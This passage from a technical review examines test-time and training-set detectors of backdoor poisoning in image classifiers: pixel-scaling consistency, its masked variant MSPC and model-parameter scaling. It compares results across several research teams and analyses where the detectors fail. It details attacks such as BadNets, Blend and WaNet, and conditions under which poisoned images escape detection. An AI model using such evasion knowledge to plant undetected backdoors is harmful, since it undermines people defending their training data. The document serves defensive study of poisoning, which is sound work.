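The trigger disappears at a pixel of value $x$ when $0.8\,n\,x\ge 1$, or $x\ge 1.25/n$. At a multiplier of 3, it disappears wherever the photograph is brighter than about 0.42. This threshold falls to 0.18 at a multiplier of 7 and 0.11 at 11. Pal and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which the Blend trigger has practically vanished at a multiplier of 7, as the calculation would suggest for any image that isn't dark. If scaling turns the whole image white, the triggered and clean versions become identical, so any model must give them the same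 label.

Clipping can also overturn the inequality behind the theorem. For example, suppose the training set contains a clean pixel of 0.6 and its blended versions, a light pixel of 0.68 and a dark pixel of 0.48. A triggered image contains one pixel of each blended value, and both are multiplied by 2. Without clipping, the squared distance to the clean value minus the squared distance to the blended value is +0.115 for the light pixel and −0.101 for the dark one. The sum is slightly positive, so the target label still has the advantage. Clipping reduces the light pixel's difference to 0.058, and the sum falls to −0.043.

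A trigger patch made only of black and white pixels looks the same at every multiplier, because a pixel of 0 stays at 0 and clipping returns a pixel of 1 to 1. Pal and colleagues' results hint that this makes poisoned images easier to detect. The pixel-scaling test with a threshold of 0.5 found 94% of the poisoned training images in their label-consistent attack, which used a 3 × 3 patch of pure black and white values. It found 57% for BadNets, which used a 5 × 5 colour patch, and 59% for TUAP, which used a similar patch. This evidence is weak, because the label-consistent attack and TUAP also distort the images in different ways, and Guo and colleagues' patch of random values was easy to detect on test images.

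Blend should be easier to find in dark photographs, since the first few multipliers strengthen its pattern there. Splitting the results by image brightness would test this, but Pal and colleagues report only totals. Clipping alone can't explain which attacks the test detects, because both Guo and colleagues and Hou and colleagues found that it detects ISSBA well, even though ISSBA's noise is fainter than Blend's pattern and should vanish just as easily.

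### Failures on individual images

Pal and colleagues examined how images that the test scored wrongly changed as the multiplier rose. Poisoned images with low scores had lost their triggers, either because clipping erased the pattern or because the patch survived but the background brightened until the two merged. Hou and colleagues describe the second problem for a white square, which stays white while everything around it also turns white.

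Clean images with high scores were often pictures of dark objects. A black dog on a pale lawn has low pixel values, so multiplying the image's pixels by 3 or 5 removes the lawn but leaves the dog's outline. The model still recognises the dog, and the test counts the stable label as a sign of poison. Pal and colleagues describe this as the most common kind of false alarm. Hou and colleagues make a similar point about clean images with many black and white pixels, which scaling hardly changes.

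Less often, the model kept predicting the original class after the object had vanished completely, as with an airplane that disappears into white in one of Pal and colleagues' examples. A model has to assign some label to a blank white image, so clean images that already have that label will seem consistent at high multipliers, whatever they show.

In Pal and colleagues' oddest case, only a yellow patch of a CIFAR-10 cat picture remained at high multipliers, but the model still predicted "cat". To test whether the patch was responsible, they cut out the pixels that had survived a multiplier of 9 and pasted them onto other images. The model predicted "cat" when the background was completely black or dim random noise with values between 0 and 0.3, but not when it was another CIFAR-10 photograph.

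Pal and colleagues call this a spurious correlation because the model had learned to associate cats with a patch that has nothing to do with being a cat. The patch acts like a weak trigger that nobody planted. Unlike a real trigger, it could not override the object in the picture, but the scaling test does not check for this. The test detects a label that depends on a feature resistant to brightening, and a clean image can have such a feature by accident.

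These are selected examples, and Pal and colleagues don't count how often each failure happens, but they plot the full range of scores. The scores vary widely for both clean and poisoned images under BadNets, and look the same for the two groups under Blend. The vanishing triggers and the surviving objects led them to add a learned mask and a slight darkening to the test.

### False alarms in the target class

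Clean images of the target class cause a more systematic problem. Hou and colleagues found high false-alarm rates for these images under BadNets and ISSBA on CIFAR-10. Under all eight attacks they measured, the test flagged a larger share of clean images in the target class than in the other classes. The eight include BATT, whose trigger is a sixteen-degree rotation of the image, and SRA, which plants a small malicious subnetwork directly in the model without poisoning any data.

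| Attack | Clean target-class images flagged | Clean images of other classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.7% | 29.0% |
| Blend | 54.3% | 19.8% |
| PhysicalBA | 90.6% | 24.0% |
| WaNet | 76.7% | 28.1% |
| ISSBA | 93.9% | 20.7% |
| BATT | 57.7% | 18.8% |
| SRA | 65.6% | 29.3% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 93.8% | 25.8% |

The exact rates depend on the threshold, which Hou and colleagues left at the public code's default. The contrast is more convincing because the rates were at least twice as high in the target class for every attack.

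Predictions may survive scaling because a backdoored model tends to give the target label to strange-looking inputs. Heavily brightened pictures are strange, so many would get the target label even if no trace of a trigger remained. Triggered images and clean images of the target class would then appear consistent because they already had that label before scaling. This could explain how the test detects ISSBA after clipping has presumably erased its noise, and why ISSBA also has the highest rate of false alarms in the target class.

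Earlier work cited by Guo and colleagues offers some indirect support for this, since ISSBA and WaNet made CIFAR-10 models unusually sensitive to noisy or unfamiliar inputs. But in one set of experiments, Guo and colleagues trained the attacked models to behave like clean ones on noisy images, and the AUROC for ISSBA stayed at 0.945. This result doesn't settle the question, because brightening an image is different from adding noise to it.

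The choice of target class could also explain the false alarms. Hou and colleagues used label 0, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10. An almost white image resembles an empty sky, and the picture that kept its label as it vanished in Pal and colleagues' example was an airplane. Since classes differ in how well their labels hold under scaling, airplanes might produce many false alarms even in a model without a backdoor. The class correction that Hou and colleagues applied should have evened out this difference, so either the correction works poorly or the false alarms have another cause. Repeating the measurement with each of the ten classes as the target would show whether the airplane class is responsible.

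Whatever the cause, the pattern makes a high AUROC less impressive than it seems. On the CIFAR-10 test set, a detector that flags every image the model labels with the target class would catch nearly all triggered images and about a tenth of the clean ones. Its AUROC would be about 0.95, even though it couldn't tell a triggered image from a clean one of the target class. A defender can't build this detector without knowing the target label, but the comparison shows that, with ten classes, an AUROC of 0.95 doesn't guarantee that a detector can make that distinction.

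The target class matters most to a defender cleaning a training set, because in an all-to-one attack every poisoned example has the target label. The hard part is telling these examples from the clean images that share the label. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the BadNets rate of 72.7% carried over to training images, the test would discard more than 3,600 of the clean images in the target class.

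### Simple datasets

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their test may fail on some simple tasks, such as classifying MNIST's white-on-black handwritten digits or GTSRB's photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They suspect that the images in such datasets are so plain and alike that a network overfits the clean examples as well as the poisoned ones. Clean images then also keep their labels under scaling, and the test can't separate them from the poisoned ones. They give no measurements for either dataset.

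Hou and colleagues later evaluated the test on GTSRB with the same network design they had used on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was lower on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 for all seven attacks, including IAD, which generates a different trigger for each image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.962 | 0.913 |
| Blend | 0.644 | 0.579 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 | 0.762 |
| IAD | 0.967 | 0.885 |
| WaNet | 0.672 | 0.309 |
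| ISSBA | 0.942 | 0.733 |
| BATT | 0.959 | 0.902 |

The average of these figures falls from 0.874 on CIFAR-10 to 0.726 on GTSRB. Hou and colleagues print an average of 0.700 for GTSRB, which does not match the figures in their own row. On the same attacks, STRIP's average hardly changed, and TeCo, which checks how predictions hold up under different kinds of image corruption, did slightly better on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. The drop therefore seems related to scaling.

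Overfitting to clean images could account for part of it. Hou and colleagues give the same explanation for a weakness in their method, which scales the model's parameters instead of the pixels. On models without a backdoor, their method wrongly flagged 6–7% of clean images from GTSRB, at most 3% from CIFAR-10, and less than 0.4% from a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Neither team measured overfitting directly.

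It can't explain the WaNet result, though. If clean images kept their labels as reliably as triggered ones, the AUROC would fall towards 0.5. It was 0.309, so the triggered images changed their labels more readily than the clean ones. Brightening must therefore also have disrupted the warp's effect on the model.

The images themselves may also explain why predictions on clean MNIST and GTSRB examples survive scaling. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are close to 0 or 1, so scaling does little beyond whitening the grey edges of the strokes. A clean "7" remains clear at any multiplier, and a network would not need to overfit to keep recognising it. Many GTSRB photographs are dark, and multiplying the pixels of an underexposed road sign can make it easier to read. Both cases resemble the dark objects in Pal and colleagues' catalogue.

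A dataset's simplicity is only loosely related to how often the test flags clean images. With a threshold of 0.5, Pal and colleagues found that the test flagged 18–19% of clean training images on CIFAR-10, 15–16% on their 200-class subset of ImageNet and 4–7% on Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-10, the simplest of the three, has the highest rate. But the ImageNet subset's rate is much closer to CIFAR-10's than to Tiny ImageNet's, even though Tiny ImageNet also has 200 classes, so the number of classes is a poor guide to how many clean images the test will flag.

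## A learned mask and a built-in threshold

The pixel-scaling test misses poisoned images when brightening erases the trigger, and it flags clean images when a dark object stays visible after brightening. Pal and colleagues designed a version of the test to address both problems and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. It is the first method in this family built for cleaning training sets. The defender trains one scoring model on the suspect dataset and keeps it fixed. The method darkens each image slightly and applies a learned mask before multiplying the pixel values.

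### The masked score

Let $C(x)$ again be the label that the scoring model predicts for image $x$. The method first computes

$$x^{M}=(x-\tau)\odot M,$$

where $\tau=0.1$ is subtracted from every pixel value and the mask $M$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. All images share the same mask. The masked scaled prediction consistency (MSPC) of the image is then

$$\mathrm{MSPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\phi_n(x),\qquad \phi_n(x)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } C(n\cdot x^{M})=C(x),\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

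with the eleven multipliers $S=\{2,3,\dots,12\}$. The label $C(x)$ comes from the original image, without the shift or the mask. The score therefore measures how often the masked picture, at different brightnesses, gets the label of the whole picture.

The shift leaves room to brighten pixels before they reach the maximum value of 1. The table gives the contrast between the light and dark parts of the Blend trigger for two original pixel values, with clipping at 0 and 1.

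| Multiplier | Pixel 0.6, no shift | Pixel 0.6, shift of 0.1 | Pixel 0.3, no shift | Pixel 0.3, shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The shift adds 0.125 to the pixel value at which the trigger disappears, whatever the multiplier. That value rises from 0.42 to 0.54 at a multiplier of 3 and from 0.11 to 0.24 at a multiplier of 11. This helps, but the trigger still disappears in the brighter parts of a photograph.

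A drawback of the shift is that it turns any pixel below 0.1 black, and black pixels stay black at every multiplier. A dark object in a clean image therefore keeps its outline even better than it would without the shift. Such objects cause false alarms that only the mask can prevent.

Where the mask is 0, the picture is black at every multiplier. Suppose the mask keeps the corner that holds a BadNets patch and blackens everything else. A poisoned picture of a frog still shows the patch, so the model keeps predicting "automobile". A clean picture of a black dog no longer shows the dog, so the model probably stops predicting "dog". Pal and colleagues assume that the mask can find the "effective part" of the trigger, meaning the pixels the model relies on.

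Mask values between 0 and 1 can protect a trigger in another way. If the mask is 0.1 everywhere, a multiplier of 10 restores the darkened image to its original brightness, with hardly any clipping. The Blend trigger on a pixel of 0.6 then still has a contrast of 0.24 at the highest multiplier, 12. A mask with small values could therefore preserve a trigger that covers the whole image, which a mask can't separate from the rest of the image. Pal and colleagues don't discuss this, but they draw the learned masks with low cut-offs, between 0.008 and 0.08 for most attacks and 0.001 for WaNet, which suggests that small mask values matter.

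They also varied the shift on CIFAR-10 and found an AUROC above 0.9 for most values of $\tau$ across several attacks, so the exact size of the shift matters little. They did not test the shift without a learned mask, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### The threshold is a majority vote

The method flags every image with a positive score. If the label agrees at 8 of the 11 multipliers, the score is $(8-3)/11=0.45$, so the method flags the image. If it agrees at 5, the score is $(5-6)/11=-0.09$, so the method keeps the image. No score can be exactly 0 because 11 is odd.

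Pal and colleagues describe this as an automated threshold. Let $a$ be the share of multipliers at which the labels agree, which is simply SPC computed on the masked picture. Each agreement counts +1 and each disagreement −1, so

$$\mathrm{MSPC}=a-(1-a)=2a-1.$$

The score is positive exactly when $a$ is above one half, so the method flags an image when at least six of the eleven labels agree. This is the same as a threshold of 0.5 on plain SPC, which Pal and colleagues use as their baseline. Doubling a score and subtracting 1 doesn't change how it ranks images, so the new scoring has no effect on AUROC. Any measured gain over SPC must come from the mask and the shift.

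With the new method, the same threshold works for most of the attacks in its tests. A fixed threshold of 0.5 on plain SPC would also save the user from choosing one, but it works badly because the share of the poison it catches varies widely from attack to attack.

### Finding the mask and the poison together

A defender who knew which examples were poisoned could fit a mask to them, and a defender who had the right mask could use it to find the poison. To begin with, the defender has neither. Pal and colleagues write the task as two nested problems. Let $w_i$ be 1 if the method flags example $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The outer problem chooses the flags:

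$$\min_{w\in\{0,1\}^N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-w_i)\,\mathrm{MSPC}\big(x_i;M^*(w)\big).$$

The inner problem fits the mask to the flagged examples:

$$M^*(w)=\arg\min_{M}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(n\cdot x_i^{M})\big)+\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the model outputs for $x$. The last term, the sum of the mask's values times a weight $\lambda$, favours small masks.

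The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one list of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The divergence replaces the count of agreeing labels. That count cannot guide gradual adjustment, because a small change to the mask usually changes no label. Suppose a model with two classes gives an original image the probabilities (0.9, 0.1). If the masked image gets (0.8, 0.2), the divergence is 0.04. At (0.55, 0.45) the label is still the same, but the divergence is 0.29. At (0.2, 0.8) the label has changed and the divergence is 1.15. The fitting procedure can therefore detect that a mask is getting worse before any label changes.

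With the mask fixed, the outer problem is trivial. Flagging an example removes its score from the sum, so the sum is smallest when the method flags every example with a positive score and no others. The whole algorithm is short:

1. Train the scoring model on the suspect dataset.
2. Set the mask to 1 everywhere.
3. Compute the MSPC of every training image and flag the images with positive scores.
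4. Keep the flags fixed and adjust the mask by gradient descent, so that the flagged images keep their predicted probabilities under scaling and the mask stays small.
5. Go back to step 3 with the new mask.
6. After the last round, flag the images by the sign of their final scores.

Pal and colleagues run four rounds. In each round, they fit the mask with ten passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and five on the two larger datasets. The mask in the outer problem depends on the flags, but the algorithm holds the mask fixed while choosing them, which Pal and colleagues call a compromise. Alternating this way is much simpler than solving the nested problem, but the result depends on where the process starts.

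### When most of the first flags are wrong

In the first round the mask is 1 everywhere, so the method flags the images that plain SPC would flag if they were slightly darkened. The results for SPC without this shift give a rough idea of how accurate the first flags are. On CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the images SPC flags are poisoned for BadNets and only 7% for Blend, a lower rate than random picking would give. The method then fits the mask to the flagged images, most of which are clean.

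It can recover if the same part of the mask helps all the poisoned images. A BadNets patch is in the same corner of every poisoned image, so they all benefit from a mask that keeps that corner. The clean images in the set have their objects in different places, so they benefit from different parts of the mask. The size penalty then removes the pixels that help only a few images. Once the mask has moved towards the patch, the next round flags more of the poison and fewer clean images, so the next mask has better examples to fit. This account is an inference from the formula, since Pal and colleagues don't report how the flags change from round to round.

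This explanation is less plausible for Blend, where few of the first flags are right and the trigger has no fixed corner. The formula allows another explanation, which doesn't require the mask to find the trigger. Suppose the first round flags ten images, which the model labels as four automobiles, two ships, two birds and two frogs. A mask that blackens nearly everything makes all ten images look alike, so the model gives them all the same label. If that label is "automobile", it matches the original label for four of the ten. In the next round, the method flags only images that the model labels as automobiles, so with the same mask, the new label matches the original for every flagged image.

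The mask may well lead the model to predict the target label. Plain SPC already flags clean images of the target class more often than other clean images, and the poisoned images carry that label too. If a backdoored model tends to give the target label to strange-looking inputs, it would probably give it to an almost black picture as well. A mask that leaves images almost black would then flag all of the poison in an all-to-one attack, along with every clean image of the target class. The formula doesn't penalise this, because the mask is fitted only to examples that the method has already flagged, whether or not they are poisoned.

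### Detection at 10% poisoning

The table compares SPC with MSPC when 10% of the training set is poisoned. Pal and colleagues trained ResNet-18 scoring models and averaged three runs for each attack. The rates use thresholds of 0.5 for SPC and 0 for MSPC, which are equivalent. Trojan is a patch attack whose trigger comes from reverse-engineering a network's last layer.

| Dataset and attack | SPC: AUROC | MSPC: AUROC | SPC: TPR / FPR | MSPC: TPR / FPR |
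|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 0.832 | 0.951 | 57% / 19% | 100% / 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 0.503 | 0.953 | 13% / 18% | 99.9% / 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 0.925 | 0.954 | 94% / 18% | 99.6% / 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, TUAP | 0.813 | 0.928 | 59% / 19% | 99.0% / 15.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 0.769 | 0.955 | 56% / 18% | 100% / 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 0.726 | 0.933 | 44% / 19% | 87.9% / 11.3% |
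| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 0.979 | 0.998 | 96% / 7% | 100% / 0.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Blend | 0.712 | 0.993 | 32% / 7% | 97.9% / 0.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WaNet | 0.991 | 0.998 | 98% / 4% | 100% / 0.5% |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 0.966 | 0.998 | 99% / 16% | 100% / 0.6% |
| ImageNet subset, Blend | 0.632 | 0.984 | 35% / 15% | 93.5% / 0.3% |

On CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.894 for MSPC and 0.656 for SPC. These averages cover the six attacks in the table and two others, DFST and a version of Adaptive-Blend with a poisoning rate of only 0.3%. Over the six alone, MSPC averages 0.946 and SPC 0.761. STRIP, which needs clean images, did better than MSPC on five of the six.

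The mask and the shift make the largest difference for Blend, where SPC is at chance on CIFAR-10, and the least for attacks that SPC already detected well, such as WaNet on Tiny ImageNet. The results also vary less between runs than SPC's for most attacks. For BadNets, the true positive rate was 100% in every run, whereas SPC's varied widely. WaNet on CIFAR-10 is the exception, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

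Pal and colleagues also compared MSPC with Meta-SIFT, the method from which they took the idea of two nested problems. Meta-SIFT selects clean examples instead of poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, it was accurate when selecting a small share of the clean images, but included more poisoned images as that share rose to between 80% and 100%. The images that MSPC kept contained no poison.

The vision transformer test used a small pretrained model fine-tuned on data with BadNets poison. MSPC's AUROC was 0.980 on CIFAR-10, 0.999 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.998 on the ImageNet subset, while SPC's stayed between 0.90 and 0.92. The mask therefore works on a very different kind of network, though this test covered only the simplest trigger.

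### Which clean images it flags

A false positive rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 means about 4,500 clean images are flagged, nearly as many as the 5,000 poisoned ones. A higher threshold wouldn't help much. For Blend, the method flags practically all of the poisoned images and 10.4% of the clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.953. These figures imply that the flagged clean images score about as high as the poisoned ones. A poisoned image scores higher than a flagged clean image about 54% of the time, counting ties as half.

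The rates are also very close to the target class's share of the clean data. If an attacker picks images at random from all classes, the target class makes up 10% of the remaining clean images in CIFAR-10 and 0.5% in a 200-class dataset. The table compares the measured scores with those of a detector that flags every image the model assigns to the target class.

| | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging the whole target class, 10 classes | 10% | 0.950 |
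| MSPC, CIFAR-10, Blend | 10.4% | 0.953 |
| MSPC, CIFAR-10, Trojan | 10.2% | 0.955 |
| Flagging the whole target class, 200 classes | 0.5% | 0.9975 |
| MSPC, Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 0.6% | 0.9983 |
| MSPC, Tiny ImageNet, WaNet | 0.5% | 0.9976 |
| MSPC, ImageNet subset, BadNets | 0.6% | 0.9980 |

This match is unlikely to be chance, because it holds for two very different numbers of classes. It suggests that the method often finds the target class rather than the poisoned images within it, as the formula allows. That would also explain why the false positive rate is much lower on the larger datasets, since one class out of 200 is a small part of the data. When Pal and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 models without the flagged images, accuracy fell by six to nine percentage points, which is roughly the drop expected from losing one class in ten.

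The evidence is indirect because Pal and colleagues don't break the false alarms down by class. Some of their results also don't fit. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate is 15.6%, so at least a third of the false alarms must come from other classes. Clean-label attacks are harder to explain, because poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with images from one class uses up the entire class. All the false alarms under the label-consistent attack and TUAP would then have to come from other classes, unless the poisoning rate is counted differently there.

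The vision transformer is the clearest exception. Its AUROC of 0.980 on CIFAR-10 implies an AUROC of at least 0.80 between poisoned images and clean images of the target class, even if every other clean image ranks below all of the poison. The mask can therefore separate poisoned images from clean target-class images in some cases, and counting false alarms by class would show how often.

If a CIFAR-10 defender has a list that contains all of the poisoned images and most of one clean class, the defender can tell which label the attacker chose but not which images with that label to keep.

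### Tests by other teams

In *FLARE*, Hou and colleagues compared SPC and MSPC with their own detector. They too trained ResNet-18 on data with 10% poison. The attacks include SIBA, which has a sparse trigger. The table shows results for attacks with a single target label, along with the false positive rate on data without poison.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, SPC: TPR / FPR | CIFAR-10, MSPC: TPR / FPR | Tiny ImageNet, SPC: TPR / FPR | Tiny ImageNet, MSPC: TPR / FPR |
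|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | – / 31.4% | – / 0.45% | – / 4.6% | – / 0.61% |
| BadNets | 100% / 19.4% | 99.1% / 13.1% | 94.6% / 27.7% | 98.0% / 40.8% |
| Blend | 98.5% / 25.8% | 100% / 10.1% | 91.7% / 4.9% | 95.9% / 0.59% |
| Trojan | 100% / 19.4% | 100% / 17.9% | 82.8% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.65% |
| WaNet | 26.3% / 30.7% | 55.1% / 18.6% | 0% / 5.3% | 0.03% / 0.45% |
| Label-consistent | 100% / 31.6% | 100% / 18.5% | not tested | not tested |
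| ISSBA | 97.9% / 15.8% | 98.0% / 10.3% | not tested | not tested |
| IAD | 100% / 15.2% | 98.0% / 11.8% | not tested | not tested |
| SIBA | 92.3% / 18.1% | 100% / 10.1% | not tested | not tested |

These figures confirm that, for most attacks on CIFAR-10, MSPC finds nearly all of the poison and flags 10–18% of the clean images. They differ from the earlier results on how much the mask and the shift improve on plain SPC. Pal and colleagues found that plain SPC catches 13% of the Blend poison on CIFAR-10, whereas Hou and colleagues found that it catches 98.5%. Both teams used the same network design and poisoning rate, so the difference probably comes from how they trained the models or built the trigger. In Hou and colleagues' later test, the mask and the shift improve results on CIFAR-10 mostly by reducing false alarms.

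On CIFAR-10 without poison, MSPC flags 0.45% of the examples, while SPC flags almost a third. The false alarms that MSPC raises under attack, at a rate of 10% or more, appear only when the model has a backdoor, so dark objects or odd pictures don't explain them. Under Blend, SIBA and ISSBA, their number is again about the size of the target class.

A single mask for all images should suit triggers that stay in one place. This assumes more than Cognitive Distillation, a related method that fits a separate mask to each image. ISSBA and IAD both use a different trigger for each image, so no shared mask can isolate them all, yet MSPC found 98% of the poisoned images from each attack. Either the different triggers have enough in common for one mask to preserve them, or the mask doesn't need to preserve them because the model gives the target label to almost any masked picture. The false positive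 rates of 10.3% and 11.8% point towards the second explanation.

The two teams' results differ most on WaNet. Pal and colleagues found 88% of its poison on CIFAR-10 and all of it on Tiny ImageNet, while Hou and colleagues found 55% on CIFAR-10 and almost none on Tiny ImageNet. Unlike Pal and colleagues, Hou and colleagues included correctly labeled training images with a similar warp, at a cover rate of 20%. A model trained with these cover images has to learn the exact warp instead of reacting to any distortion, and brightening or masking a picture may destroy the detail it relies on. Plain SPC fails on the same data, so the weakness seems to come from pixel scaling and not only from the mask.

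The BadNets result on Tiny ImageNet is the most worrying for the algorithm. MSPC flagged 40.8% of the clean images, compared with 27.7% for SPC in the same test and 0.6% for MSPC in the original paper. If SPC's rates are a fair guide to the first round, about 28% of the images flagged in that round were poisoned. That is slightly better than for BadNets on CIFAR-10 in the original experiments, where the algorithm recovered. Here the later rounds apparently made the flags less accurate. Most of the false alarms must come from outside the target class, because that class makes up only 0.5% of the clean data. Hou and colleagues don't explain the result, and without repeated runs it is hard to say whether it was an unlucky start or a regular problem.

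Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested MSPC on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the target class was larger than the other nine. They trained a variant of ResNet-18 and ran MSPC with its official code and recommended settings against ten attacks, each with a success rate above 90%. The averages below are calculated from their results for the individual attacks.

| Size of the largest class | SPC: average TPR / FPR | MSPC: average TPR / FPR |
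|---|---|---|
| 2 times each other class | 74% / 33% | 77% / 28% |
| 100 times each other class | 53% / 29% | 31% / 10% |

With the milder imbalance, MSPC is only slightly better than SPC. For BadNets it found 88% of the poison but flagged 45% of the clean images, far more than in either earlier test on CIFAR-10. With the stronger imbalance, it found less poison than SPC but raised fewer false alarms. Lin and colleagues used ten attacks, including several that neither of the other teams ran, and were comparing the older methods with their own new one, which uses a small set of clean images. But they measured a true positive rate of 23% for BadNets under the stronger imbalance, and the original paper reported nothing close to that.

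Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to reliance on statistics of the whole dataset, which the largest class dominates. MSPC scores each image separately against a fixed threshold, so this criticism can apply only to its scoring model and its mask. The scoring model is the same kind as SPC's, but the mask depends on every image flagged so far. When one class makes up 92% of the data, most of those flagged images are likely to be clean pictures from that class. If the mask had picked out the target class here too, MSPC would have flagged more than 90% of the clean images. It flagged about 10% of them and missed most of the poisoned images, so the mask seems to find neither the trigger nor the target class on such data.

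## Scaling the model instead of the image

Tests that multiply pixel values must clip any result above 1, the maximum pixel value. *IBD-PSC*, which Hou and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, leaves the image unchanged and multiplies parameters inside the model. These also affect the prediction, but they have no maximum value. Hou and colleagues designed the method as a firewall for models trained by someone else, but they also tried it on a training set.

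### The parameters that the method multiplies

A network layer computes many numerical features of an image. Most convolutional image classifiers then apply batch normalisation, which keeps those features in a steady range. It turns a feature with value $a$ into

$$b=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are two parameters that the network learns. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch of images. Afterwards the network uses stored averages.

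Multiplying both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 multiplies the output by 1.5. For example, with a stored mean of 2, a standard deviation of 4, $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=1$, a raw value of 6 becomes 3. With $\gamma=3$ and $\beta=1.5$, it becomes 4.5.

The next layer's stored mean no longer fits these larger values. Suppose that layer has a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$. A feature of 3 used to become 1, but after amplification to 4.5 it becomes 2.5. A feature of 1.5 used to become −0.5, which the activation function would set to 0. Amplified to 2.25, it becomes 0.25, which the activation function keeps. Amplification therefore changes the pattern of features as well as their size, and the distortion can build up over several layers. If the network recomputed $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the amplified features, the next layer would cancel most of the effect.

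Hou and colleagues first measured this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, which has twenty batch-normalisation layers. They poisoned 10% of the data with BadNets, WaNet or BATT, which uses rotation as its trigger, and amplified one more layer at a time, starting from the last. In a model without a backdoor, average confidence in the original label fell at almost the same rate for clean and triggered images. In the three backdoored models, it fell for clean images but hardly changed for triggered ones. They call this effect parameter-oriented scaling consistency (PSC).

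### From amplified models to a score

The detector needs a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, 100 by default, to decide how many layers to amplify. It works as follows:

1. Multiply $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in the last batch-normalisation layer and measure the model's error on the clean images.
2. Add the layer before it, then the one before that, until the error exceeds 60%. Call the number of amplified layers $k$.
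3. Build five models, which amplify the last $k$, $k+1$, $k+2$, $k+3$ and $k+4$ layers.
4. Take the label that the original model predicts for an image, and average the confidence of the five amplified models in that label.
5. Flag the image if the average is above 0.9.

In symbols, if $\hat F_i$ is the model with its last $i$ layers amplified and $y'$ is the label from the original model,

$$\mathrm{PSC}(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=k}^{k+4}\hat F_i(x)_{y'}.$$

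For one ordinary backdoored model, the procedure chose $k=10$, so the five models amplified the last 10 to 14 layers.

Hou and colleagues illustrate the score with a clean image for which the model's confidence in the original label is 0.60. That confidence drops to 0.45 under one amplified model and to 0 under another. For a poisoned image, the confidence starts at 1 and never goes below 0.99.

With a threshold of 0.9, the method flags an image only when all five models still predict the original label, because five confidences no greater than 1 can average more than 0.9 only if each is above 0.5. The pixel test with five multipliers and a threshold of 0.5 requires only three matching labels. Hou and colleagues also found that counting matching labels instead of averaging confidences raised the false positive rate for all eight attacks they checked, both inside and outside the target class.

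The choice of layers matters more than the other settings. Amplifying every layer lowered the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.664 for Blend and from 0.980 to 0.224 for the label-consistent attack. Starting from the first layers instead of the last worked for BadNets and ISSBA but did poorly for Blend, BATT and the label-consistent attack. Hou and colleagues suggest that the triggers in those three attacks resemble ordinary image features in the early layers. Detection improved as the multiplier grew towards 1.5 and then levelled off. Multipliers below 1 made detection worse.

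### A theorem about distant features

By Theorem 3.1, amplifying one batch-normalisation layer of a backdoored network can make the layer's output vector arbitrarily long, and there is a length $M$ beyond which the network assigns the target label to every input. Predictions would then change for clean images from other classes that the network used to classify correctly, but not for triggered images.

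The proof assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and that the network picks the class whose cloud best accounts for the features. If class $c$ has centre $\Gamma_c$ and width $\sigma_c$, the network prefers the target class $t$ to class $c$ when

$$\frac{\lVert b-\Gamma_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma_c^2}-\frac{\lVert b-\Gamma_t\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}>0.$$

Far from all the centres, the left side grows like $\tfrac12\left(1/\sigma_c^2-1/\sigma_t^2\right)\lVert b\rVert^2$. It is positive whenever the target class has the wider cloud.

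For example, suppose images have a single feature, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for ships, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for automobiles, the target class. A value of 3 is about six times as likely for a ship as for an automobile. If amplification doubles the value to 6, it is still twice as likely for a ship. Tripling it to 9 makes it more than a thousand times as likely for an automobile, even though 9 is closer to the ships' mean.

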